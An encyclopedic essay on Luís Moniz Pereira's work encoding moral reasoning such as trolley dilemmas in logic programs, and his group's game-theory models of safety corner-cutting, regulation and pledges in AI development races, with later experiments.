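# Luís Moniz Pereira on machine ethics and AI races

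## Moral reasoning as logic programs, to 2016

Luís Moniz Pereira (born 1947) is a Portuguese computer scientist and emeritus professor at NOVA University Lisbon. He has spent much of his career on logic programming, in which programmers write if-then rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. From the late 2000s he used the technique to express moral reasoning. With The Anh Han, Francisco C. Santos and Tom Lenaerts, he also built mathematical models of how cooperation spreads through a population, which led to models of races between AI developers. According to his Academia Europaea profile, he was founding president of the Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Association in 1983 and received Portugal's National Medal of Scientific Merit in 2019. The profile also lists a 1977 paper he wrote with David Warren and Fernando Pereira, which compares Prolog, the best-known logic programming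 language, with the older language LISP.

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines some capacity for moral decisions. Pereira's main technical work on it is *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016), a book he wrote with Ari Saptawijaya, who had just finished a doctoral thesis on the subject in Lisbon. One part of the book covers the reasoning of a single agent, and the other covers the survival of moral behaviour in a population. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed account of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira aim to show that logic programs can express competing moral positions and reproduce the verdicts already in the literature. They do not defend the moral principles they encode or try to resolve the dilemmas. Their programs' agreement with those verdicts is therefore evidence of what the language can express, but little evidence about ethics.

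### Rules, assumptions and might-have-beens

A logic program is a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The rule `library_closed ← weekend` means "the library is closed if it is the weekend", and a comma between conditions means "and". Negation by default, written `not`, lets the computer treat a statement as false when nothing in the program establishes it. Given only `library_open ← not strike`, the computer concludes that the library is open. If the fact `strike` is added, it no longer draws that conclusion. This suits moral rules, most of which have exceptions.

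Abduction is reasoning from an observation or goal to assumptions that would explain or achieve it. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya give the example of a library that closes at weekends, and also on weekdays when the librarians are absent, which a strike would explain. When asked why the library is closed, the program returns two answers: it is the weekend, or it is a weekday and there is a strike. If renovation would also keep the librarians away, the program finds a third possible answer, that it is a weekday and there is renovation. But the city permits renovation only at weekends, so this answer is ruled out by an integrity constraint, a rule that marks some combination as inadmissible. A program like this has most of the machinery a moral agent needs if its possible answers are actions instead of explanations and its constraints rule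 out actions that are wrong.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had some past fact been different. Ordinary logic handles these badly because it treats any "if" statement with a false first half as automatically true, and the first half of a counterfactual is false by design. In *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2015) therefore borrow a three-step procedure from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and leave out its probabilities. They illustrate it by asking whether a forest that burned after a lightning strike would have burned without the lightning.

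1. Abduction: find background facts that explain what happened, say a storm and no barbecue.
2. Action: set "lightning" to false by hand and cut the rule that makes lightning follow from the storm, leaving everything else alone.
3. Prediction: run the rules again and see whether the fire still follows.

The forest doesn't burn without the lightning, so the lightning made the difference. If the program had instead selected both a storm and a barbecue in the first step, the forest would have burned anyway. The authors treat the choice between such explanations as a pragmatic matter, which the programmer can settle with constraints or preferences.

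### The first trolley programs

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track where one man is standing. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people in the surveys that Pereira and Saptawijaya relied on accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man. These judgments fit the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a good act but not as the means to it. Researchers identified this fit, since the people surveyed had trouble explaining their own judgments.

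In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009), Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote six such cases as programs for a system called ACORDA. The computer first generates the available actions by abduction. Watching is always one of them, and throwing a switch is another if the program includes a side track. It then follows the rules forward from each action to its consequences. A constraint discards every scenario that contains an intentional killing, and the program keeps the remaining scenario with the fewest deaths.

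In the switch case, both actions satisfy the constraint, so the program selects the one that causes one death instead of five. In the footbridge case, the constraint rules out pushing the man, so the bystander can only watch, even though five people die. If there is a rock on the bridge beside the man, the preferred scenario is the one where the bystander pushes the rock. The program applies the constraint before ranking outcomes by deaths, so a forbidden act stays forbidden however many lives it would save. Saptawijaya and Pereira compare this to the dual-process model in psychology, in which quick intuition resists using harm as a means while slower deliberation weighs welfare. The constraint corresponds to intuition and the ranking to deliberation. The analogy is neat, but a program that runs in this order isn't evidence that people reason in the same order.

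A bigger problem is that the programmer supplies the label "intentional". In the switch program, the rule for saving the five carries a tag meaning "no intentional killing". In the footbridge program, another rule attaches the "intentional" tag whenever the thing that stops the trolley is human. So before the program starts, the programmer has already answered the question that people argue about. The authors also had to adjust the ranking by hand. For a variant with either a man or a rock on the bridge, they wrote a replacement rule to throw out the scenario where the five die even though a usable rock is there. They later conceded part of this, writing in the counterfactuals paper that a constraint against impermissible acts works only if someone has described the case in enough detail for it to apply.

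### Had the man not been hit

The counterfactual test is a way to get rid of the label. The computer works out from the causal rules whether the harm was a means. Here is the switch case, simplified from a program by Saptawijaya and Pereira:

```
five_saved        ← trolley_diverted
man_hit           ← trolley_diverted, man_on_side_track
trolley_diverted  ← throw_switch
man_on_side_track
```

The footbridge version is an adaptation, on the pattern of a wartime example that the two authors did publish:

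```
five_saved        ← trolley_stopped
trolley_stopped   ← man_hit
man_hit           ← push_man
```

Ask of each: had the man not been hit, would the five still have been saved?

In the switch case, the observed facts are that the trolley hit the man and the five lived, and abduction explains both by `throw_switch`. The counterfactual test sets `man_hit` to false and disables the rule that produces it. The bystander still throws the switch and the trolley still leaves the main track, so `five_saved` still follows. The man's death was therefore a side effect, and the doctrine permits the act.

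In the footbridge case, abduction explains the facts by `push_man`. If `man_hit` is set to false, nothing stops the trolley, so the computer can no longer derive `five_saved` and treats it as false by default. The five would not have been saved if the man had not been hit, so his death was the means of saving them, and the doctrine forbids the push. Neither program contains the word "intentional", and the verdict depends on the man's place in the chain of causes.

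The wartime example compares two bombings that kill the same number of civilians. In terror bombing, the attacker kills civilians to terrorise the enemy into surrender. In tactical bombing, the attacker destroys a military target, which ends the war, and civilians nearby die. Pereira and Saptawijaya query both programs on whether the war would still have ended if the civilians had not died. The answer is "no" for terror bombing and "yes" for tactical bombing, so the first is judged impermissible and the second permissible, in line with the doctrine.

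This is a real improvement on the labels, but the verdict still depends on an accurate description of the situation. In one of Pereira's scenarios, an agent in fog sees what looks like a straight side track, diverts the trolley and passes the test. When the fog lifts, the side track turns out to loop back towards the five, who are alive only because the man's body blocked the way. With that one fact changed, the answer to the same question becomes "no" and the act is impermissible. Pereira reasonably treats this as a feature, since the agent can defend its act as permissible on what it knew at the time and can show the derivation of both verdicts. But it also means that whoever writes the line describing the track determines the verdict.

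The test has a further weakness: a backup cause can make it misclassify a means as a side effect. Suppose the push also dislodges a rock that would have stopped the trolley a metre further on. Had the man not been hit, the rock would have saved the five, so the test classes his death as a side effect, even though his body stopped the trolley. The barbecue obscures the lightning's role in the forest fire in the same way. The doctrine, as the 2009 paper quotes it, also concerns *intended* means, while the test uses causal dependence as a stand-in for intention, and the two do not always match.

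Strictly applied, double effect forbids diverting the trolley onto the looping track, yet many philosophers think doing so is permissible. To accommodate the case, the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a "doctrine of triple effect", which permits acting *because* a harm will occur but not *in order that* it occur. Pereira and Saptawijaya capture this distinction with a second question: if the man had not been pushed, would he have escaped being hit? If he was standing on the loop all along, there was no push to undo, so the counterfactual fails and triple effect permits the diversion. If the agent pushed him there, the counterfactual holds and both doctrines forbid it. The first answer has a weak basis, because it depends on the programmer not having listed pushing among the possible actions.

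It is also unclear what the "correct" output for the loop case should be, because a program built to agree with the majority needs a stable majority view. The 2009 paper counted the loop among the cases that people judge impermissible, but the later paper cites a survey in which 56% of respondents judged it permissible.

### What the three systems do

The examples rely on three pieces of software that run in XSB Prolog. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) describe how they fit together in *Abduction and Beyond in Logic Programming with Application to Morality*. TABDUAL performs abduction and stores the answers for reuse. For example, lightning requires a storm and a low-flying plane. If TABDUAL has already found that a certain kind of cloud explains a storm, a later query about lightning reuses that answer and adds the plane's altitude. EVOLP/R handles change by stamping each changeable fact with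 a time, holding new facts back until a query needs them, and then passing their effects up through the rules. Saptawijaya and Pereira (2014) combined the two in *Joint Tabling of Logic Program Abductions and Updates*. The prototype QUALM runs the counterfactual test on a further development of that combination. In QUALM, an intervention takes place at a fractional time, say 1.01, between the real states 1 and 2, and another update at 1.02 cancels it, so the program can treat an event as if it never happened while keeping the record that it did.

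A story about a robot and a princess shows how the parts work together. The robot must rescue her from a castle guarded by a ninja and a giant spider. Its chance of surviving a fight is 0.7 against the ninja and 0.4 against the spider. With no moral rule switched on, it forms no intention to save her. With a "utilitarian" rule that requires a survival chance above 0.6, it fights the ninja. The princess then objects to killing humans. Her condition conflicts with the stored answer, "fight the ninja", and the robot finds no acceptable plan. She adds a "knight" rule that requires rescue at any cost, so the robot fights the spider and dies. Each change in the robot's behaviour can be traced to one named rule that somebody switched on.

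A third strand handles uncertainty. In 2012, Pereira and Han imagined a jury that must decide whether someone on a bridge deliberately pushed a man, though nobody saw the push. Evidence that the accused was running, or that the bridge was slippery, changes the probability of intent, and the program returns "guilty" only if that probability meets a standard of 0.95.

### Morality in populations

The book's other part addresses the concern that an agent that reasons well may still lose out to neighbours that don't. It uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population. Each player earns a payoff from meeting others and tends to imitate players who earn more. Occasionally a player switches to a strategy at random, which the field calls mutation.

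The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, two cooperators each take a penalty of 2 points and two defectors each take 6, while a lone defector takes 0 and leaves the cooperator with 10. If one member of a population of a hundred cooperators mutates into a defector, it does better than everyone around it and others copy it. Defection spreads until everyone takes penalties of 6 instead of 2, though all would have preferred to keep cooperating. Pereira and his co-authors asked which added dispositions, such as recognising intentions, making commitments and apologising, could stop defection from spreading.

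Some arithmetic with the same penalties (an illustration, not one of their published results) shows why a prior commitment can help. Two players agree in advance that whoever defects owes the other 5 points, and that the debts cancel if both do. Against a cooperator, a player loses 5 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player loses 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, since the 5 points owed reduce the penalty of 10. Cooperation is the better choice either way. The agreement is worth making only if each player loses less than 4 points in setting it up, the gap between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, a 2017 paper by Luis Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, is about players who accept agreements but leave others to bear the burden of arranging them. The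 group later applied the idea to safety pledges between AI developers.

Guilt has a similar limitation. *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality* (Pereira, 2021) summarises a model of repeated play in which guilt-prone agents count their own transgressions and, past a threshold, punish themselves and resume cooperating. If they do this whatever their partner is like, agents without guilt outcompete them and cooperation fails to emerge. Cooperation can thrive if they atone except when a partner has defected without showing guilt.

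In evolutionary models, apology can similarly help to mend broken agreements. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied apology among language-model agents. Han is one of the senior authors, but Pereira is not an author. They told pairs of agents running the same model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, let each agent decide whether to apologise, and then asked for its next move. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and seldom otherwise. After exploiting a partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of the cases where it apologised and 41% of those where it didn't. Mistral Large 3 apologised even after its partner had exploited it, and all 30 of those trials in which the agents had no earlier history ended with both sides defecting.

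Mutual cooperation did not reliably follow when an agent that had exploited its partner offered compensation with its apology. It followed in all 29 cases for GPT-5.5 and all 8 for Gemini, but in only 3 of 14 for Claude and 1 of 30 for Mistral. The agents chose whether to apologise and pay, so these figures don't show that an apology caused anything. They also don't test the evolutionary models, because no agent in the experiment copied a more successful neighbour.

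### Written rules and trained models

The apology experiment is still relevant to the logic programs because it shows the other way of giving a machine principles. AI laboratories now do this mostly by training. They adjust a model's billions of numerical weights using text, demonstrations, ratings and written statements of principle, without writing rules like `man_hit ← push_man`. This has a major practical advantage, because a language model can take a dilemma in plain English, including one its makers never thought of. QUALM needs a person to translate every case into rules first, and the 2016 work does not remove that requirement.

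The trained model doesn't supply a derivation. It can give a reason, but that reason is just more output and may have little to do with what the model does next. Ufeoshi and colleagues had their agents pick a reason from a list. Among agents that had just exploited a partner and chose "repair trust", about 74% of Claude's trials went on to mutual cooperation. Only about 23% of Mistral's trials did, and roughly half of Mistral's trials ended in mutual defection. In a logic program, the stated reason is the computation that produces the verdict, so anyone can change one fact, run the program again and see how the verdict changes. This makes a bad premise easy to find but doesn't correct it.

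In his 2021 talk, Pereira said that people do not know their own morals well enough, or in enough detail, to program them readily, and that a general machine morality would not come soon. He suggested starting with well-defined norms for particular places, such as hospitals, libraries and nursing homes.

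## The 2020 model of when AI developers cut safety corners

Pereira's group had used evolutionary game theory to study cooperation in general, and in 2019 they applied it to the competition to build powerful AI. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed a research agenda that would first model an unregulated race, then one in which competing teams reward and punish each other, and then one in which an institution rewards and punishes them.

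The main predecessor of the 2020 model was a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams have a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the 2016 model leaves every firm with nothing. Han and colleagues objected that its teams could not change strategy over time and that it left out incentives. They also argued that a team that ignores safety in an AI race mainly makes its own product more dangerous, whereas everyone shares the risk of climate change. Their agenda isn't quite consistent on this, since it also describes a disaster in which all teams lose. In the 2020 model, the setback falls only on the team that ignored safety, and some of the model's advice depends on that assumption.

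In an early result included in the agenda, teams that always ignored safety took over the population across a wide range of settings when the prize was large. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, is known for sustaining cooperation in repeated games, but it lost here because its cooperative start let the unsafe team get ahead.

### The game

Francisco C. Santos joined them for the full model, *To Regulate or Not*, which appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2020. The derivations are also in a preprint, *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). Two developers race to dominate some field of AI. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE work, and a developer who always works safely needs W rounds on average to finish. The other quantities are:

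- b, the market benefit available in each round, which the developers split in proportion to their speed;
- B, the prize for finishing first, which they split if they tie;
- c, the cost of safety work, which only a SAFE developer pays;
- s, the speed advantage: an always-unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds;
- p_r, the setback risk: the probability that an always-unsafe developer loses all its gains (a developer who is unsafe half the time runs half the risk);
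- p_fo, the probability that unsafe work comes to light in a given round, in which case the developer earns no market benefit in that round.

A developer caught cutting safety corners in every round would still collect the prize, B, if it finished first and avoided a setback.

These races take place within a population of 100 developers. Each follows one of three strategies: Always Safe, Always Unsafe, or Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. A developer who compares itself with another adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns on average and β is how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With β = 0.1, a developer who earns 10 points less than the other copies it about 73% of the time. Mutations are so rare that the population settles on one strategy before the next mutation occurs. The result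 is the share of time the whole population spends using each strategy.

### A short race

In a short race, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market benefit b or the safety cost c, so b and c hardly matter. Payoffs are averages per round, so a developer who finishes early earns more per round.

If both developers are safe, they split the prize after W rounds and each earns B/2W per round. If both are unsafe, they split it s times sooner and each earns sB/2W, but keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. Universal safety therefore pays more when

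B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Which conduct spreads is a separate matter. Imitation favours a strategy if one newcomer using it is more likely to take over the population than a newcomer using the other strategy would be in the reverse case. In a large population, that is the strategy that earns more when half the developers follow each. A safe developer earns B/2W against a safe rival and next to nothing against an unsafe one, who takes the whole prize. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) × sB/W against a safe rival and (1 − p_r) × sB/2W against an unsafe one. Safe conduct is favoured when

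B/2W > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W), which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The two thresholds divide races into three zones. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Zone | Setback risk at s = 1.5 | Pays the group more | Spreads by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | below 0.33 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | safe | unsafe |
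| Compliance | above 0.78 | safe | safe |

Han and colleagues recommend regulating unsafe work only in the dilemma zone. They expect regulation to have no effect in the compliance zone, because developers there already end up working safely. They expect it to reduce social welfare in the innovation zone, where social welfare means the racers' average payoff.

### A worked case

Suppose that B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.6. This race is in the dilemma zone. Two safe developers each earn 50 per round from the prize, plus 2 from the market, minus 1 for safety, which makes 51. Two unsafe developers would each earn 75 from the prize and 1.5 from the market, but they keep only 40% of that on average, or 30.6. The authors' payoff formulas give these averages for every pairing:

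| Payoff per round to | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| Always Unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 | 60.6 |
| Conditionally Safe | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

Developers choosing between Always Safe and Always Unsafe face a prisoner's dilemma in which UNSAFE is defection. A developer gets a higher payoff from Always Unsafe whichever of the two strategies its rival uses, but each gets 51 if both play Always Safe and only 30.6 if both play Always Unsafe.

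The threat of retaliation does not deter unsafe development in this model. It can deter defection in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a defector gains once and then suffers for many rounds. Here, a Conditionally Safe developer facing an Always Unsafe rival works safely in round one and unsafely from then on, but it is already behind and, at equal speed, never catches up. The Always Unsafe developer still takes the whole prize and earns 60.6, slightly more than it would against a rival that never retaliated. Retaliation affects only the few points of market benefit in each round, while the prize is worth 150 per round to the winner before accounting for the risk of a setback.

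The zones describe where the population spends its time in the long run, which can differ from what it does at first. At a setback risk of 0.9, well inside the compliance zone, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones earns 1.8, while the unsafe ones earn about 7.7. With the same payoffs, roughly 14 of the 100 developers would have to be safe before safe developers earned more than unsafe ones, and the population would have to reach that number by chance. A regulator might therefore help a population stuck in unsafe work by pushing it past that threshold. Pereira and his co-authors allow for something like this when they say that encouragement could speed up the adoption of the right conduct outside the dilemma zone.

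### A long race

If the race takes a million rounds, the same prize comes to only 0.01 per round, and developers depend on the market benefit instead. Speed drops out of the comparison between universal safety and universal unsafety, and detection becomes important. Universal safety now pays more when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / (b(1 − p_fo²)).

With b = 4 and c = 1, that threshold is 0.5 if nobody ever detects unsafe work and 0.33 if p_fo is 0.5.

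The dilemma also reverses, for example when p_fo = 0.5 and the setback risk is 0.2. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns 1.8, because it gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught, while the unsafe one earns 0.96. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, with UNSAFE as the cooperative move. Imitation leads all the developers to choose safety, although they would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should promote risk-taking in this zone, and that less monitoring would raise social welfare. Where the setback risk is high, they find that welfare peaks at an intermediate level of monitoring.

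Han, Pereira and Lenaerts explained this in plain language in an article for The Conversation, *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*. They wrote that "AI sprints" need regulation most urgently, and that regulating "AI marathons" could stop them from reaching their potential.

The marathon advice has a weaker basis than the sprint advice. The model applies the setback risk once per race, so a million rounds of unsafe work are no riskier than a hundred. Also, racers gain when everyone skips safety because they save its cost, and safe products earn no more in this market than unsafe ones.

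The preprint's payoff formulas also assign no setback risk to a Conditionally Safe developer who meets an unsafe rival, even though that developer works unsafely in every round but the first. This hardly matters in a short race, where such a developer earns almost nothing, but in a long race it makes Conditionally Safe look much better than it should. With no detection, b = 4 and c = 1, imitation favours Conditionally Safe over Always Unsafe once the setback risk passes 0.25. If the Conditionally Safe developer ran the same risk as its rival, that threshold would rise to 0.5, exactly where universal safety starts to yield a higher payoff, and the reversed dilemma would disappear. With the same b and c, the dilemma would remain only where detection exceeds about 18% per round, because Always Safe then does well enough without help from Conditionally Safe developers.

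### More racers and shared setbacks

In a short race, safe conduct spreads less easily when there are more developers. The group's threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but the threshold for safe conduct to spread rises to 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where N is the number of developers and H_N is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With s = 1.5, this second threshold rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five, and the compliance zone shrinks towards nothing as N grows. This happens because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

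In a long race, adding competitors instead widens the range in which unsafe work earns the group more, because developers share a fixed market while each safe one pays the full safety cost. With b = 4 and c = 1, five safe developers would each earn 0.8 per round and pay 1, so all of them would lose money.

In another version of the model, when an unsafe developer has a setback, its safe rival also loses some fraction of its own payoff, up to all of it. The short-race thresholds do not move, because the safe rival had almost nothing to lose. In the worked case, a fully shared setback cuts its payoff from 1.8 to about 0.7, a small change beside the unsafe developer's 60.5. In a long race, sharing the setback makes unsafe work more common, because staying safe no longer protects a developer from its rival's failures.

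### Harm to the public

In the model, setbacks that spread affect only other developers in the race. Han and colleagues mention possible repercussions for society and refer readers to the appendix, but the calculations there cover only the developers. A disaster that injured millions of people and bankrupted one company would count only as the loss of that company's payoff.

The advice to leave the innovation zone alone depends on the model's omission of harm to outsiders. Suppose a setback in an unsafe race harms outsiders by h times the value of the prize. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that universal safety is then better for racers and outsiders combined when p_r exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). With s = 1.5 and no outside harm, the threshold is still 0.33. It falls to 0.17 if the harm equals the prize, and to 0.03 if the harm is nine times the prize. The racers' own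 payoffs do not change, so they still choose unsafe work, and most of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone.

The model also leaves out the public's gains from useful AI that arrives sooner. The researchers' article in The Conversation gives better cancer diagnosis as an example of a benefit that might be lost under heavy regulation. Ignoring outsiders may be a tolerable simplification for a product whose failure would mostly hurt its maker, but it is a poor one for systems that could cause a catastrophe, which are among those the 2019 agenda was meant to address.

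Later researchers have filled only part of this gap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake. In his illustrative case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Gan assumes the 75%, which he takes from a published scenario, and his comparison counts only what the laboratories themselves stand to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the game on people and acknowledge a similar limit, since their experiment also used private risk.

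### The forfeited prize

The model also enlarges the dilemma zone by assuming that the prize disappears when an unsafe developer finishes ahead of a safe one and then has a setback. The safe developer is still in the race, with a working product and no competitor, but it gets only its market benefit. The appendix has no case in which it inherits the prize. Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han kept this rule in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020).

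Suppose instead that the safe developer goes on to finish and collects B. It would then earn an extra p_r × B/W per round on average against an unsafe rival. Putting this into the imitation condition gives an upper threshold of (3s − 1)/(3s + 2). For s = 1.5 that is 0.54 instead of 0.78, so the dilemma zone would shrink to about half its width. (This is a calculation from the paper's payoffs, not a result its authors published.)

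In the worked case, where the setback risk is 0.6, a safe developer facing an unsafe one would earn 61.8 instead of 1.8. That is about twice what it could earn by being unsafe as well, so its best reply would be to stay safe and let the rival fail. If two unsafe developers also had independent setbacks, and the only one to avoid a setback took the full prize, the dilemma zone would cover only setback risks from about 0.58 to 0.59.

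Whether the prize should survive depends on the kind of setback. If a company's product fails and customers go to a more careful competitor, the safe developer should inherit the prize. If the failure leads the public to reject the technology, or destroys the market, the prize may well be gone for everyone. The 2019 agenda raised concerns about that kind of rejection, which offers some defence of the model. But such a setback would be a shared disaster, which fits poorly with a model in which the risk is private.

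Han and colleagues present the game as a baseline for others to build on, and they list several limits. The model does not allow for the possibility that unsafe work, once discovered, might slow the whole field and lengthen the race. Public trust might also affect the timing, and general AI might require the results of many separate races, each with its own length and risks. They built a theoretical model because data on the race were not available. In the journal version, they call the race "idealised" and take no position on whether a real one exists, noting that belief in a race can be enough to produce one. They therefore advise policymakers to find out how long the race will be and how risky it is to ignore safety before regulating.

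## Fines, rewards and pledges, and the experiments of 2026

In the 2020 model, unsafe work spreads in some races even though the racers would earn more if everyone were safe. Its four authors asked in two follow-up papers how penalties, rewards and pledges would change such races. Other researchers have since had people and language models play versions of the game, and economists have modelled firms that plan ahead instead of imitating each other.

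### Slowing rivals down or speeding them up

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let developers change each other's speed instead of imposing fines. A "punisher" always works safely, and gives up some of its own speed to slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate with it. A "rewarder" also works safely, and gives up some speed to make a safe rival faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. The race is the short one from the 2020 model, with the same prize, length and costs as in the worked case.

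Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and that punishing takes 1 unit of speed from each side. The punisher comes to a standstill, and the unsafe rival drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so its prize per round falls to about a third. By the authors' formula, imitation then favours punishers over unsafe developers once the setback risk passes 0.60, instead of 0.78. If each side loses 1.5 units, nobody finishes and the threshold falls to 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Punishers and their rivals both get nothing from those deadlocked races, but punishers do well against each other. Even very inefficient punishment therefore helps in this race, whereas in ordinary cooperation games punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

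But punishers and Always Safe developers earn the same when there is nobody to punish, so the population can drift from punishing to Always Safe. Unsafe developers then do well against the Always Safe ones, and the cycle starts again.

Punishment that barely slows the punisher causes a different problem. If a punisher gives up 0.1 units of speed to slow its rival by 1, it moves at 0.9 against the rival's 0.5 and wins the prize. Punishers then spread even where the setback risk is low. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers would each average 67.5 per round from the prize and two safe ones only 50, so becoming safe leaves the racers worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But the model leaves out harm to the public, and safety that leaves the racers worse off could still benefit everyone else.

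Rewards avoid over-regulation, but rewarders remain rare because a developer who accepts the extra speed and gives none back takes the whole prize. Rewarders can still help by displacing unsafe developers, after which Always Safe developers displace the rewarders. This requires a reward that adds more speed than the rewarder gives up. For example, if a rewarder gives up 1.5 units to provide 3, the threshold against unsafe developers falls from 0.78 to 0.44. When punishers and rewarders were in the same population, punishers displaced rewarders because they accepted rewards without giving any. Rewards would probably need an outside sponsor, such as a government, to last.

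The authors recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions when regulators can tell early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft and medical products. They mention that a company might slow a competitor for its own advantage, for instance with a cyber-attack, but they model only safe developers punishing unsafe ones. That omission matters because the punishment that works best in the model, which sets the target back a lot and the punisher only a little, would also be the most tempting to abuse.

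In all these models, any developer can meet and copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira, Lenaerts and Han dropped this assumption in a 2022 *Scientific Reports* paper on heterogeneous settings. They placed developers on networks, including some where a few hubs have far more connections than the rest. The conflict between individual and group interest shrank considerably on those networks, and the authors suggested that regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a small minority. It is unclear how far this applies to a race among a handful of leading laboratories that all watch each other.

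### Punishing only broken pledges

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira proposed punishing only developers who sign a safety agreement and then break it. Han, Santos and colleagues summarise the idea in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, writing that companies may make binding agreements or opt out without repercussions.

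Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the results with those of earlier models. Blanket sanctions reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but also in the innovation zone, where racers gain from unsafe work. Sanctioning only pledge-breakers greatly reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone without this over-regulation.

A simplified calculation based on the worked case from the 2020 model, not one of the authors' results, helps explain why. At a setback risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 30.6. Suppose that signers work safely with each other and unsafely with everyone else, and that they all keep their word. A signer earns 51 against another signer and 30.6 against an outsider, while an outsider earns 30.6 against anyone, so signing spreads. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers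 would earn about 69 each, so nobody gains by signing and the risk-taking continues. Retaliation failed in the 2020 model because a developer learned of its rival's conduct only after falling behind, whereas with a pledge it has that information before the race starts.

The information is useless if signers can cheat. In the same case, a signer who cheats earns 60.5 against an honest signer, who earns 1.8. If half of the signers cheat, the penalty must average about 19 points per round for imitation to favour honesty. If only half of the cheats are caught, each one caught must lose about 38. The pledge therefore works only if someone can detect breaches and is willing to punish them.

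The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is a weaker kind of pledge. Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. Even if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from his assumed 75% to 53.6%. He finds that when one laboratory slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so a pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds all of them. Letting laboratories opt out therefore does more harm in his model than in a two-developer race where a signer can respond to a refusal.

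### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of the race on people recruited online. Each participant played one race against a stranger, in which both acted as companies competing for "technological supremacy". Safe work moved a player forward by one step per round and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended at random, with a 0.2 chance after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. Unsafe work also earned more points in every round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and left the safe player with 0.6.

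The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds that a player had spent on unsafe work, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race, but only a winner or tied winner could suffer one.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would make fewer unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. They also measured each person's appetite for risk by offering a choice of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but this measure did not predict unsafe choices.

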